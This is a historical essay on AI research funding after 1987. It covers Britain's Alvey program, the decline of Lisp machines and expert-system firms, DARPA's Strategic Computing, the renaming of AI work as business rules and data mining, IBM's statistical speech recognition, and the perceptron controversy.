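Michie's Turing Institute did fairly well out of the Alvey program. It was at Strathclyde University, which had six IKBS projects worth about £810,000 and tied for fifth place among universities. Alvey also sent people, mostly from private companies, to the Turing Institute or Imperial College for six months to learn IKBS methods. Thirty-six had trained by May 1987, and some may well have learned rule induction there. Alvey had not shut Michie out, so exclusion doesn't explain his complaint. But he still resented Lighthill's report, and he may have been too ready to see its influence in later decisions.

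For now, his claim about the motive for the name is well supported and his claim about machine learning is only plausible.

### More researchers, few products

The program greatly increased research capacity. *Contemporary Cybernetics* (1989) summarizes an evaluation of IKBS by the consultant Erik Arnold, who judged it a big success in reviving British AI. When Japan announced its project, Britain had very few scientists in the field and probably only one university department able to do the work. Lam quotes the official reviewer's estimate that Alvey added 150 or 200 professional staff to academic AI. By 1987 the division had 103 projects, more than any other part of the program, involving 36 universities and polytechnics.

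Lam objected that extra staff were a means to an end, and asked where the results were. Companies had been slower to take part. Forty-nine of the projects were purely academic and only seven were purely industrial. More than half the companies joined just one project. In November 1984 Oakley said he was getting very worried about IKBS because industry was doing too little research, and called the division's commitments so far "very scrappy".

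The program's monitoring officers rated how well companies were exploiting the industrial projects. In 1986 they rated 26 percent of IKBS projects good or excellent, compared with 43 percent of microchip projects and 39 percent of software engineering projects. They rated 23 percent of IKBS projects poor or bad, the largest share in any of the four subjects. Microchips and software engineering were already closer to the market, so IKBS would probably have trailed them even if it had been run well.

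POPLOG, a set of programming tools from Sussex University, did well. The company Systems Designers sold it around the world, and it had over 600 licensed sites. Alvey put more than £280,000 into improving it, but Sussex had developed it before Alvey started. Other projects were fragile. Cambridge University and a small company, High Level Hardware, tried to adapt a computer for logical inference, but the project ended after nine months because two assistants left. In 1987 Plessey stopped work on a word processor that would take dictation, partly because it could not raise the money in the City of London.

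Georghiou reports that academics were particularly critical of their industrial partners and that few companies were willing or able to use the results. Rules about buying British equipment made things worse. One project was delayed because its contract required a British machine instead of an American one, and someone compared the two to a Trabant and a Ferrari. Oakley also bought an untried GEC computer, the Series 63, in bulk for patriotic reasons, and later called the purchase an expensive mistake. It hurt IKBS researchers more than software engineers.

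In *Look Back in Alvey*, Oakley concluded that the program had improved cooperation between universities and industry and trained skilled people, but had led to few commercially successful products. He thought research money was not enough unless conditions also encouraged companies to invest, and he blamed years of high interest rates. The government's own evaluation put more of the blame on the program's design, which limited it to "pre-competitive" research, meaning technology that companies would still have to turn into products.

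### The money goes again

The government rejected proposals for a program to follow Alvey. According to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee, AI research continued at a reduced scale in industry and at the universities that had led it in the early 1970s, but nobody coordinated it nationally. Some people call this period Britain's second AI winter. Georghiou thinks the lack of commercial follow-up contributed to it, though less explicitly than Lighthill contributed to the first.

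The size of the cut is unclear. Ostler writes that the government cut 90 percent of the money for research collaboration within Britain. He also compares Alvey's £200 million over five years with less than £60 million over three years for its successor, a fall of a little over half per year. The successor had much stricter limits on funding companies, and few companies applied, so actual spending may have fallen further than the budget.

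The government was ending a whole program, including microchips and software engineering, and IKBS ended with it. This time no critic had singled out AI, as Lighthill had. The name IKBS had been chosen to avoid prejudice against AI, and it could not protect the work once the government decided to stop funding this kind of research altogether.

Both the Abingdon workshop and the Alvey committee had said that IKBS needed ten years. By the time Ostler became responsible for it in 1988, nobody in his department remembered the plan. In 1990, Ostler described the field as going through withdrawal, and Michie wrote that Britain's AI winter might be nearing its end.

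## What collapsed after 1987, and what did the survivors call themselves?

In the United States, customers stopped buying Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run AI software, in the late 1980s. Companies that sold expert systems lost money, and DARPA cut its AI budget and moved toward high-performance computing. Much of the technology stayed in use through the 1990s under names such as "business rules" and "data mining". Most of these names came with a change in the technique or the customers. There is very little evidence from the time that researchers kept the term "AI" out of their proposals.

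### Lisp machines

Most AI researchers in the 1980s programmed in Lisp, a language McCarthy had developed for working with symbols. Two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold workstations with processors designed to run Lisp efficiently, and Texas Instruments was another large supplier. Senator (2026) points out in *Implications for AI Research* that the machines often came with sophisticated programming tools. The most expensive machines cost about $50,000.

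Meanwhile Sun and Apollo were selling general-purpose workstations, which could also run Lisp, to many more customers at far lower prices. Symbolics lost more than $25 million on sales of $104 million in its 1987 fiscal year. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing, concludes that the rapid progress of general-purpose workstations undermined the Lisp machine industry, which had close ties to the Strategic Computing Initiative.

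A new name would hardly have saved Symbolics, because its customers could do the same work on a cheaper computer. Some had also lost interest in Lisp. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), a transcript of a reunion of expert-system founders, Brian McCune of Advanced Decision Systems (ADS) recalls that no client wanted a product written in Lisp, because they did not know how they would maintain it. ADS rewrote its document-search program in C, a more widely used language, and it ran much faster.

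### The expert-system companies

Several of the new companies sold "shells", expert systems with the knowledge taken out. Stanford researchers had made an early one, Emycin, by removing the medical rules from Mycin and keeping the program that applied them. In principle, a bank could add rules about loans to a shell and get its own expert system.

Senator thinks shells failed as a business because they left customers to collect the knowledge, which was the expensive part of the job. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, report that Mycin's 475 rules took 20 person-years to produce, or about 24 rules per person per year, although some of that time presumably went into working out the method. Customers wanted a product that already contained the rules for their industry.

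The rules also needed constant maintenance. Suppose a computer maker's system has rules for how many disk drives fit in a cabinet and how much power each cabinet needs. When the company brings out a drive that draws twice as much power, a programmer has to add it and find every rule based on the old figure. Changing one of those rules may affect which cabinet another rule selects, so orders unrelated to the new drive may come out wrong, and someone has to retest them. The system cannot learn any of this from the orders it processes. The recollections in *AI memories* also list the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules among the technical reasons for the industry's failure.

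By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. Even at $100,000 a person, they would have cost about $6 million a year, which DEC could easily justify if its claimed savings of more than $40 million a year were real. A company that saved $1 million could not have afforded a similar team, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Businesses that had bought software to automate expertise found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. Relational databases, which also came out of research laboratories and startups at about this time, became standard in large companies.

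DARPA hoped to make expert systems cheaper by paying for a general shell that programmers could load with knowledge from any field. It gave contracts to Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, both of which Edward Feigenbaum had helped to found. IntelliCorp had started in 1980 as IntelliGenetics, selling genetics software, and Roland and Shiman write that it changed its name to sound more like a computer company when it applied to DARPA. IntelliCorp won about $1.3 million in 1984. The new name probably mattered less than the shell the company was already selling, or the DARPA official who insisted on funding another such project.

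Neither company produced the general tool, and both went back to building systems for one customer at a time. Teknowledge's version was late and incomplete, and the company could not sell it commercially. General Motors, a major investor, wanted its programs in C, but the second DARPA contract did not allow Teknowledge to spend the money on translating its tool from Lisp.

The companies disappeared more slowly than the word "collapse" suggests. Teknowledge merged with another firm in 1989. But by Senator's dates, two other leading firms, Carnegie Group and Inference, were not acquired until 1998 and 1999, and IntelliCorp did not sell its assets until 2019.

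### DARPA changes direction

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician turned computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in the fall of 1987. He had recently argued in an encyclopedia article that expert systems owed their successes to clever programming for narrow tasks, and that AI researchers had not yet found any general principles. He thought AI was possible in theory but compared the existing approach to rowing to the moon.

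Roland and Shiman, whose history DARPA commissioned and later stopped funding, describe Schwartz's reviews. On the West Coast, he sat at one end of a hotel dining hall while contractors came in one at a time and had fifteen minutes or less to justify their funding. At Carnegie Mellon, he heard a half-hour briefing on three years of progress and replied that he saw no new ideas. Feigenbaum, however, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

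The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Funding for expert systems fell from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990. These were severe cuts, but Strategic Computing had earlier raised annual AI spending from $14 million to $44 million. If the figures cover roughly the same work, DARPA was still spending about twice as much on AI in 1989 as before the boom, before adjusting for inflation.

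Schwartz objected to the rule-based method itself, so a contractor could not have satisfied him by renaming a rule-based system. He did fund other approaches, including a machine-learning program that drew on case-based reasoning, in which a computer looks for a similar past problem and adapts its solution. Case-based reasoning was a specialty of Robert Simpson, one of the managers whose AI programs Schwartz was cutting.

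The National Research Council gives figures for the whole federal government, in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI research, including Strategic Computing | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Basic AI research, DARPA | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |
| Basic AI research, agencies outside the Defense Department | 12 | 16.5 | 23.5 | 26.5 | 35 |

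Total spending was still rising in 1988, when Symbolics was already in trouble. DARPA's money for basic research fell by $8 million that year, while agencies outside the Defense Department added $8.5 million, so some researchers may have been able to change sponsors and keep calling their work AI. But the figures stop before the 1989 cuts, and the council warns that budget categories for programs like Strategic Computing are somewhat arbitrary.

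### How Strategic Computing disappeared

DARPA had promised Congress that Strategic Computing would produce intelligent machines, and by the late 1980s Congress wanted to see products. DARPA stopped publishing annual reports on the program after 1988. The next year Stephen Squires, who ran its work on computer design, drafted a plan for a second phase. The original plan had a diagram of the program's goals in which "machine intelligence" had its own level, and Squires moved it under "software". DARPA never released the new plan. Its director, Craig Fields, did not mention Strategic Computing by name at the budget hearings of March 1990.

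Roland and Shiman credit Fields's quiet changes with saving many of the projects and most of the money. This is some of the best evidence from these years that keeping a name out of sight can protect research. But Fields also changed the work by getting the military services to commit their own money, which gave them more say, and by pushing projects to deliver something usable.

The Pilot's Associate, a Strategic Computing project, was an expert system meant to help fighter pilots. After it gave an impressive demonstration in March 1988, DARPA moved it out of Strategic Computing and told the Air Force to turn it into a finished product for an existing aircraft. The engineers chose safer technology, and the project lost much of its research, though it kept its name and funding. An Air Force scientist who worked on it thought the resulting displays were anything but intelligent.

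Squires's parallel computers, which split a problem among many processors, did much better. DARPA had supported several for AI, including the Connection Machine, made by Thinking Machines. By 1987 Squires saw that they would also be good at numerical work, and a new model with better arithmetic came out that April. The High Performance Computing Act, which promised such machines for scientific "grand challenges" like modeling the weather, did not become law until December 1991. The computers had therefore started to change well before the program got its new name. For 1992 the White House requested $638 million for high-performance computing across the government, an increase of $149 million.

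Thinking Machines had perhaps the most AI-sounding name in the industry, and DARPA kept buying its computers. In 1993 critics complained that the agency was favoring it, and Squires lost his job. The company filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Strategic Computing formally ended on June 30, 1993, after spending just over $1 billion.

DARPA's AI research continued under broader headings. In 1991 the agency split its computing office in two and put AI in the Software and Intelligent Systems Technology Office. The National Research Council reports that by 1995 a program called "Intelligent Systems and Software" was receiving about $60 million. That money also paid for software development and manufacturing automation, so we can't compare it directly with the earlier AI budget.

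### Old rules, new names

"Knowledge-based systems" was the mildest of the new names. The National Research Council writes that some users switched to it because "expert system" implied a level of ability the programs often lacked. The programs stayed the same, and the old name remained in use. A 1990s review that the council cites put the North American market for expert systems at roughly $250 million, with more than 12,000 stand-alone systems in use.

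Software vendors and corporate programmers adopted the terms "business logic" and "business rules" during the 1990s and early 2000s. A friend who had worked in AI asked the industry analyst Curt Hall when "expert systems" had become "business rules management systems", and Hall (2006) used that question as the starting point for *Why "Business Rules Management Systems"?*. One company that made the transition was Neuron Data, an expert-system startup. According to *AI memories*, it eventually became part of Fair Isaac, which sold its technology as a rules engine.

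The rules didn't have to change. An insurer might require a manager to approve any driver under 25 with two accidents. In 1986 an underwriter could have typed the applicant's details into a separate expert system that contained this rule. Fifteen years later, the company's main policy software could apply it automatically to every application. Senator stresses this move from stand-alone programs into ordinary business systems, and notes that Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products. A customer who already had the database no longer needed to buy "AI" at all. This seems to explain the new name better than embarrassment about the old one does.

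The evidence on "decision support" is weaker. Senator lists it among terms people used to avoid saying "AI", but he doesn't name a project that switched. McCune's company was already a DARPA contractor called Advanced Decision Systems in 1986, before the crash. Its founders had treated AI as one tool among many, along with operations research and the mathematics of control systems, but this did not protect them when the market turned. They sold the company in 1991 for about $10 million, and McCune thinks it would have sold for $20 million two years earlier, when AI was more fashionable.

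ADS also produced the clearest case of an expert system ending up under a different label. In 1981 it began building RUBRIC, a program based on Emycin, to find relevant documents for government analysts. ADS rewrote the program in C and in 1988 set up a venture-backed company, Verity, to sell it. Verity released a packaged version for personal computers in 1993 and went public in 1995 "as an Internet company". McCune was skeptical of this description, since Verity was barely a PC software company at the time.

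Calling itself an Internet company may well have helped Verity sell shares, but it can't explain how the technology survived the first years of the winter, because Verity had raised its venture capital seven years earlier. By 1995 it also had a faster program that ran on cheap computers and did something many people suddenly needed.

### Names for different methods

"Data mining" and "knowledge discovery" mean looking for useful patterns in large collections of data. Senator describes both as drawing on machine learning. Like Donald Michie's rule induction, they started from records a company already had, but they also used statistics and much larger databases.

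Researchers could use the new terms without leaving AI. The AAAI sponsored an annual conference on the subject from 1995 until the conference became independent in 1999. The AAAI's own 1987 conference had already grouped papers on machine learning with papers on acquiring knowledge for expert systems. A separate name and conference probably helped the subject attract people from outside AI, but it started with the AI community's support.

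The term "intelligent agents" came into wide use in the mid-1990s. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, so even a thermostat counts as a simple one. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organized their 1995 textbook around the idea. Their ideal agent estimates how likely different outcomes are and picks the action with the best expected result. *Between the Booms* explains that this brought AI closer to economics and operations research. In business, people hoped that software agents would search computer networks for bargains on their behalf. The idea involved new methods, and Russell and Norvig were not using it to avoid the old name, since they called their book *Artificial Intelligence*.

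"Computational intelligence" was mostly a collective name for neural networks, fuzzy logic (which allows statements to be partly true) and genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm starts with a set of possible solutions and repeatedly combines parts of the better ones. Haigh regards it as a fairly standard kind of optimization with exciting biological vocabulary. Some people may have liked the name because it avoided "artificial intelligence", but they did not apply it to the old rule-based programs.

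### What the counts can tell us

The fall in AI conference attendance between 1986 and about 1999 is a poor guide to how much research was lost. The conferences of the mid-1980s had started to feel like trade shows, and some of the people who stopped coming had probably been there to sell software or look for jobs. Attendance had fully recovered by the early 2010s, but it was spread over about a dozen specialized conferences, whereas two general ones had dominated before. The size of the recovery depends on which conferences we count as AI.

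Word counts can't reliably show whether researchers stopped their work or continued it under another name. In Google's collection of English texts, "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in the late 1980s, and both terms fell steeply in the 1990s. By 2010, writers were using "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as at its peak. The counts also cover only English texts, and *How the AI Boom Went Bust* notes that AI publications and funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

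Senator counted words in the titles of papers at an annual conference on AI applications. From 1989 to 1996, the conference accepted only systems that were in use.

| Year | Papers | Titles with "expert" | Titles with "knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 3 |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 7 |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
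| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 1 |

These numbers are too small and uneven to show a trend. "Expert" fell from eight titles in 1991 to one in 1992, then rose to five. It appeared in 20 percent of titles in 1989 and 22 percent in 1996. Combining the years helps a little. "Expert" hardly changed, appearing in 24 percent of titles from 1989 to 1992 and 22 percent from 1993 to 1996. "Knowledge" fell from 22 percent to 15 percent, but the difference is only a few papers.

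Senator also reports that "expert systems" disappeared from titles at the AAAI's main conference during these years. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because reports on working systems had had their own conference since 1989. Titles had also never been a reliable guide to content. In 1983, at the height of the boom, only six of the 19 papers in the main conference's expert-systems category had "expert" in the title.

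### Did researchers avoid "AI" in proposals?

Senator writes that during AI winters "proposals avoid the term AI" and use substitutes such as "machine intelligence", "decision support" or "optimization". He may be right, but he gives no examples, and he was writing more than thirty years later as part of a general theory of how booms end. "Machine intelligence" would be an odd substitute at DARPA, where it was the main goal of Strategic Computing in 1983 and the phrase Squires played down in 1989. Haigh writes that some corporate AI groups carried on under other names, but this is also a later account and concerns companies rather than grant proposals.

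First-hand accounts are scarce, and the ones we have are about selling software. The man at the 1984 panel who was trying to drop the term "AI" worked for a large company and spoke before the crash. McCune remembered customers who disliked Lisp and investors who had lost interest in AI, but he did not describe removing the term from a proposal.

Universities kept using the name AI openly. Haigh has found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the field in large numbers. Grants did become harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdocs. In 1991, well into the winter, the two main American computing societies listed AI and robotics among ten subjects that every computer science student should study.

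The managers of DARPA's AI programs defended them as AI. In November 1987 Simpson and his colleague Allen Sears called Raj Reddy, the president of the AAAI, for help, because their superiors were demanding to know what the field had achieved. Simpson listed more than eighty AI systems in use or in prototype, and argued for the field inside and outside the agency. He did not persuade Schwartz, but according to Roland and Shiman he did persuade Fields, who restored much of the money for basic AI research in 1991.

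## Why did speech recognition and neural networks survive outside AI?

Research on speech recognition and neural networks grew in the late 1980s, just as symbolic AI was running into trouble. Many of the researchers had never called their work AI, so they didn't have to drop the label. Speech recognition survived mainly because IBM paid for it for about twenty years and DARPA later found a way to measure its progress. Neural network research had a harder time. A few researchers in engineering and psychology departments kept working on it, and the methods became widely useful only when computers were much cheaper. There is little evidence that calling the work "machine learning" or "deep learning" brought in money that the name "neural networks" would not have.

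### Speech as an AI program

In 1969, three years after his committee's report on machine translation, John Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. He compared its appeal to funders with the appeal of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment," complaining that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything definite from it.

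Liberman wrote in *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary, that the letter did even more damage than the translation report. Most American companies and universities either stayed out of speech recognition or worked only on very limited problems, such as recognizing separate words from a small vocabulary.

Pierce thought a machine could not take general dictation unless it knew a language about as well as a native speaker. Bell Laboratories' 1952 machine, Audrey, had only compared the sound of a spoken digit with stored patterns. Green (2026), reviewing *Divination Engines* by the media scholar Xiaochang Li, explains that Pierce's criticism gave AI researchers an opportunity, because a machine that knew language would have to reason.

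ARPA started its Speech Understanding Research program in 1971 as part of its AI work. The goal was to build, within five years, a system that could accept connected speech from many speakers, using a 1,000-word vocabulary on a restricted task, with less than 10 percent error. Only wrong interpretations counted as errors, so a system could mishear a word and still succeed if it worked out what the speaker wanted. One contractor was Bill Woods's group at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company near Boston. The cover page of the company's *Speech Understanding Systems* (1976) lists its two-year contract at $1,041,261.

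Carnegie Mellon had the best results, and the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* describes three of its systems. The Hearsay team chose chess as its task because the game has well-defined rules and vocabulary. In 1974 James and Janet Baker built Dragon, which used statistics instead of hand-written rules. Bruce Lowerre's Harpy used "beam search", which follows the most promising interpretations of a sentence and drops the rest. So the AI label did not keep statistical methods out of the program.

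Accounts differ on whether the program succeeded. Its steering committee reported in *Speech understanding systems* (1977) that Harpy handled a vocabulary of 1,000 words from five speakers and got 91 percent of sentences right. The committee concluded that the program had shown that speech understanding was feasible. According to other histories, none of the final systems met the original requirements, which included running in close to real time. The committee was judging a program it had overseen, and five speakers is a small sample, but Harpy's 9 percent error rate was within the program's limit.

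DARPA did not start another major speech program until the mid-1980s. George Heilmeier, its director from 1974 to 1977, told DARPA (2007) that he read every funding order before signing it. He wanted to know what difference a project would make to national security and what its "midterm and final exams" were. Harpy had arguably passed such a test, but a system limited to five speakers and 1,000 words had no obvious military use. Heilmeier recalls giving the Secretary of Defense a list of priorities that included stealth aircraft and submarine detection but not speech. The program had also run for its planned five years, so it could have ended without anyone turning against AI.

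### How IBM's method worked

IBM started a speech group at about the same time. *Between the Booms* explains that the company wanted new uses for its mainframes because smaller computers were taking its customers. Fred Jelinek, an information theorist who joined from Cornell University in 1972, led the group, and IBM did not think of the group's work as AI. The company had lost interest in AI long before the first AI winter. The National Research Council mentions an internal IBM report from about 1960 that strongly opposed broad support for AI.

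Jelinek's field, information theory, had been through a slump. In 1956 its founder, Claude Shannon, warned that it had become a bandwagon whose "somewhat artificial prosperity" could collapse overnight. Liberman writes that by 1972 people working on speech and language had largely forgotten it. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that a statistical model could not tell a grammatical nonsense sentence from an ungrammatical one, because neither would have occurred before. A professor at MIT's AI laboratory taught a student that "if you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." Jelinek's approach was out of fashion under any name, but IBM was willing to fund it.

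The IBM program transcribed a recording by looking for the words that had most probably produced it. For each possible sentence, it multiplied two numbers. One measured how well the words fit the sounds, and the other measured how likely the words were to occur in that order. Bob Moore, who worked on computers and language, explains in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek* that the second number comes from estimating the probability of each word from a small, fixed number of words just before it.

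Suppose a lawyer dictates "the judge will hear the case." The program also considers "the judge will here the case," which sounds identical, so the recording can't decide between them. Instead, the program looks at how often pairs of words occur in a large collection of legal text. These counts are invented:

| Word pair | Times the first word occurs | Times the pair occurs | Probability of the second word |
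|---|---|---|---|
| will hear | 10,000 | 50 | 0.005 |
| hear the | 1,000 | 300 | 0.3 |
| will here | 10,000 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| here the | 4,000 | 200 | 0.05 |

For "hear", the program multiplies 0.005 by 0.3 and gets 0.0015. For "here", it multiplies 0.0002 by 0.05 and gets 0.00001. The other pairs, such as "the judge", are the same in both sentences and don't affect the comparison. The sentence with "hear" is therefore 150 times as likely, and the program chooses it without any information about what judges do. If the words had sounded slightly different and the recording had fit "here" ten times as well, the sentence with "hear" would still have been 15 times as likely.

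If the word pair "will here" never occurred in the collection, its estimated probability would be zero, and the program could never transcribe "the company will here be called the seller." One solution is to give unseen pairs a small probability. This also weakens Chomsky's argument, since the model can then rank two sentences it has never seen. Later work showed that he was wrong about statistical models in general.

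The other solution is to collect more text, which was scarce in the 1970s. IBM found much of what it needed in legal documents from its defense against antitrust suits, which it had transcribed into 100 million machine-readable words. By 1984 the system worked reliably with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe took all night to process a sentence. Most sponsors would have seen that as a reason to stop, but IBM sold mainframes, and Li argues that the method attracted the company because it wanted to create demand for more powerful computers.

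### Common evaluation

In 1986, while Strategic Computing was still funding AI, Charles Wayne started a new speech recognition program at DARPA. He required participants to run their experiments the way Jelinek's group did. All the groups received the same training and test material, and a computer scored their results by a formula fixed in advance. For transcription, the usual formula adds up the wrong, missing and extra words and divides the total by the number of words spoken.

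This practice, called common evaluation, answered Pierce's complaint by letting groups run experiments. A group could change one part of its program and see whether the score improved. Liberman thinks DARPA's main aim at first was to convince skeptics that researchers were not deceiving their funders again. Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten.

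The 1970s program also had a numerical target, but its groups worked on different tasks and the decisive test came after five years, so it was hard to tell which ideas had helped. With common evaluation, a DARPA manager could show every year that errors were falling and which methods were responsible. According to Liberman, this proof of gradual progress justified stable funding for several decades, even without a hugely successful product. Newcomers could also join more easily because DARPA had already defined the task and supplied the data.

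DARPA extended its funding to related problems, including text retrieval, summarization and machine translation. Machine translation had been in disrepute since the 1966 report, but IBM revived it in the late 1980s by applying its statistical methods to French and English. Researchers openly called this work machine translation, although DARPA's broad heading was "human language technology". The field recovered under its old name because it had a new method and scores that measured its progress.

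Good scores did not guarantee funding. Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* reports that DARPA's funding for speech declined in the late 1990s. By then companies were selling the technology. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, made by veterans of the IBM and Carnegie Mellon teams, could transcribe continuous speech on a home computer. In 1984 the method had to run overnight on a mainframe, so the research could not have become a product without cheaper computing.

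### What the scores left out

Li is more critical of common evaluation than Liberman is. In a passage Green quotes, she argues that statistical methods had an advantage more because they produced "the type of systems that could be tested most effectively" than because they produced the best ones.

A score based on the number of wrong words can mislead. Suppose a speaker says "the judge will not hear the case." One system writes "here" for "hear" and another leaves out "not." Each makes one error in seven words, about 14 percent, but only the second reverses the meaning. A group that spent a year preventing such reversals would gain almost nothing on this measure. Scoring the interpretation, as the 1970s program did, would have distinguished the two errors. A funder can therefore reduce the problem by choosing a better measure, though interpretations are harder to score automatically.

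Common evaluation also helped statistical methods spread from speech to written language. When Moore first heard Jelinek speak in 1984, he was sure the approach could not be useful. About five years later he began meeting Jelinek often at DARPA events and gradually changed his mind, as did much of his field. From 1989 to 1994 DARPA ran a joint workshop for speech and language researchers, and by about 1992 statistical methods of analyzing sentences had become mainstream, displacing hand-written rules. DARPA was paying for much of this work, so some researchers may have changed methods to keep their grants rather than because of the scores.

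Shared data helped too. In 1989 IBM donated its collection of Canadian parliamentary debates, in matching English and French versions, for other researchers to use. According to Cieri, Liberman and colleagues in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*, the Linguistic Data Consortium was founded in 1992 because limited access to data was holding the field back. Having 100 million words of text helped researchers with statistical programs much more than those with rule-based ones.

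Liberman was a participant and was writing an obituary, so he naturally stresses the successes. But the products worked, which suggests that the scores measured something useful. Li's argument is mainly about research that people didn't do. Nobody can say how good knowledge-based systems would have become with the same money and data, although they received most of ARPA's speech funding in the 1970s and made little progress.

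### The perceptron controversy

The neural networks of the 1950s and 1960s depended much more on a few individuals. The most famous was Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, which the US military funded as an experiment in recognizing images. It had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs.

In their 1969 book, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with one layer of adjustable weights cannot learn some simple distinctions. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each either on (1) or off (0), and be required to fire only when exactly one of them is on. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, w₁ or w₂, and fires if the sum is greater than a threshold t. For it to fire when either input alone is on, w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. For it not to fire when both are off, t must be zero or more. But then w₁ + w₂ must also be greater than t, so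 the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit can detect that at least one input is on, another can detect that both are on, and the output unit can fire when only the first of these fires. But it was not clear how to train such a network, because any of the weights in the earlier layer may have caused a wrong output.

Minsky and Papert said that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile", but they called this an "intuitive judgement" and had no proof. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that they had mistaken "a temporary handhold" for "the final structure". Many readers still took their book as a verdict on all neural networks. Minsky later said that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book put a stop to them.

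In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) found that two of the three main American groups had stopped working on neural networks before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out in 1969. Bernard Widrow's group had trouble with its machines in the mid-1960s and turned to antennas and telephone systems. The Stanford Research Institute stopped its neural network work when the funding ran out in 1966 and moved to robotics and symbolic AI. Only Rosenblatt's group at Cornell was still working on perceptrons in 1969.

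Rosenblatt also had funding problems. Marvin Denicoff, who managed research at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could give projects hundreds of thousands or even millions. He was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to get larger sums well before Minsky and Papert's book appeared. At a memorial in 1971, a colleague said that Rosenblatt had recently received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and blamed the Mansfield Amendment for ending that funding. The two men disagreed about how much money Rosenblatt had, but neither blamed Minsky and Papert for his funding problems.

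Olazaran argues that symbolic AI won because it had stronger allies, especially ARPA, and that Minsky and Papert's view of larger networks was no more compelling than Block's. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), he adds that the story of a decisive refutation helped legitimize symbolic AI. He is right that the 1969 proofs did not settle what larger networks could do, but he may underrate the technical problems. Nobody had a good way to train several layers, and Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the naval office, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

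Funders who had lost interest in the research would probably not have paid for it under another name. Yovits and Denicoff knew Rosenblatt's work well and doubted its prospects or practical value.

### Engineering, psychology and "machine learning"

Widrow's technique, a rule for adjusting weights according to the size of the error, was first developed for neural networks. He then applied it to signal processing, where a telephone engineer could use it without believing anything about brains or intelligence. The label changed along with the application, and the work continued because the rule was useful.

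Others kept working on neural networks directly. Stephen Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, did so despite what he called the "political hostility" of Minsky and Papert. Olazaran describes the neural network researchers of the 1970s as isolated individuals, too few to challenge the accepted view.

Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who found that many researchers in the larger surrounding field already defined themselves by "pattern recognition" or "machine learning" in the 1950s and 1960s. Much of this work took place in engineering schools, largely separate from AI. These researchers can't have chosen "machine learning" to escape an AI winter, because they were using the term before the first one began. The name may still have become more attractive later, when "AI" carried a stigma.

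Neural networks also survived in cognitive science, because psychologists wanted models of how people think and had no reason to limit themselves to symbolic ones. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, published an influential account of back-propagation, a way to train networks with several layers. The computer measures the error at the output, works backward through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Hinton had studied psychology and also AI, at Edinburgh, so one of the people who revived neural networks had trained in the British AI field that they had long competed with.

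Neural networks quickly became fashionable under their own name. In the late 1980s, Pennisi reported in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* that courses were turning students away and companies were investing millions of dollars in the research. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) began in 1987, when Symbolics was losing money on Lisp machines. Some AI departments welcomed neural network researchers. When Haigh, then a student, profiled the AI group at Manchester University in 1994, two of its seven members worked on neural networks, and its professor counted the networks among AI's few successes.

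The first prominent practical success came at Bell Laboratories. In the mid-1980s, researchers there began training neural networks to read handwritten digits, using data from the US Postal Service, which wanted to read ZIP codes automatically. By 1996, commercial check-reading machines used the technology. Bell Laboratories could afford to support the work for about ten years, and customers could easily tell whether a machine read their checks correctly.

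### Did "neural network" in a title hurt a paper?

Around 2000 neural networks went out of fashion again, this time among machine learning researchers. People often say that just having the term in a title could get a paper rejected. One source for this is *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003), which says the NIPS organizers pointed out in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Titles that mentioned support vector machines, Bayesian networks or variational methods did better.

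The remark is secondhand, gives no figures, and covers one conference in one year. The organizers would have had the full list of submissions, so they could have known whether it was true, but outsiders can't easily check. ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2000* (2000) lists accepted papers, several of them on support vector machines, but any calculation would also need the titles of the rejected ones.

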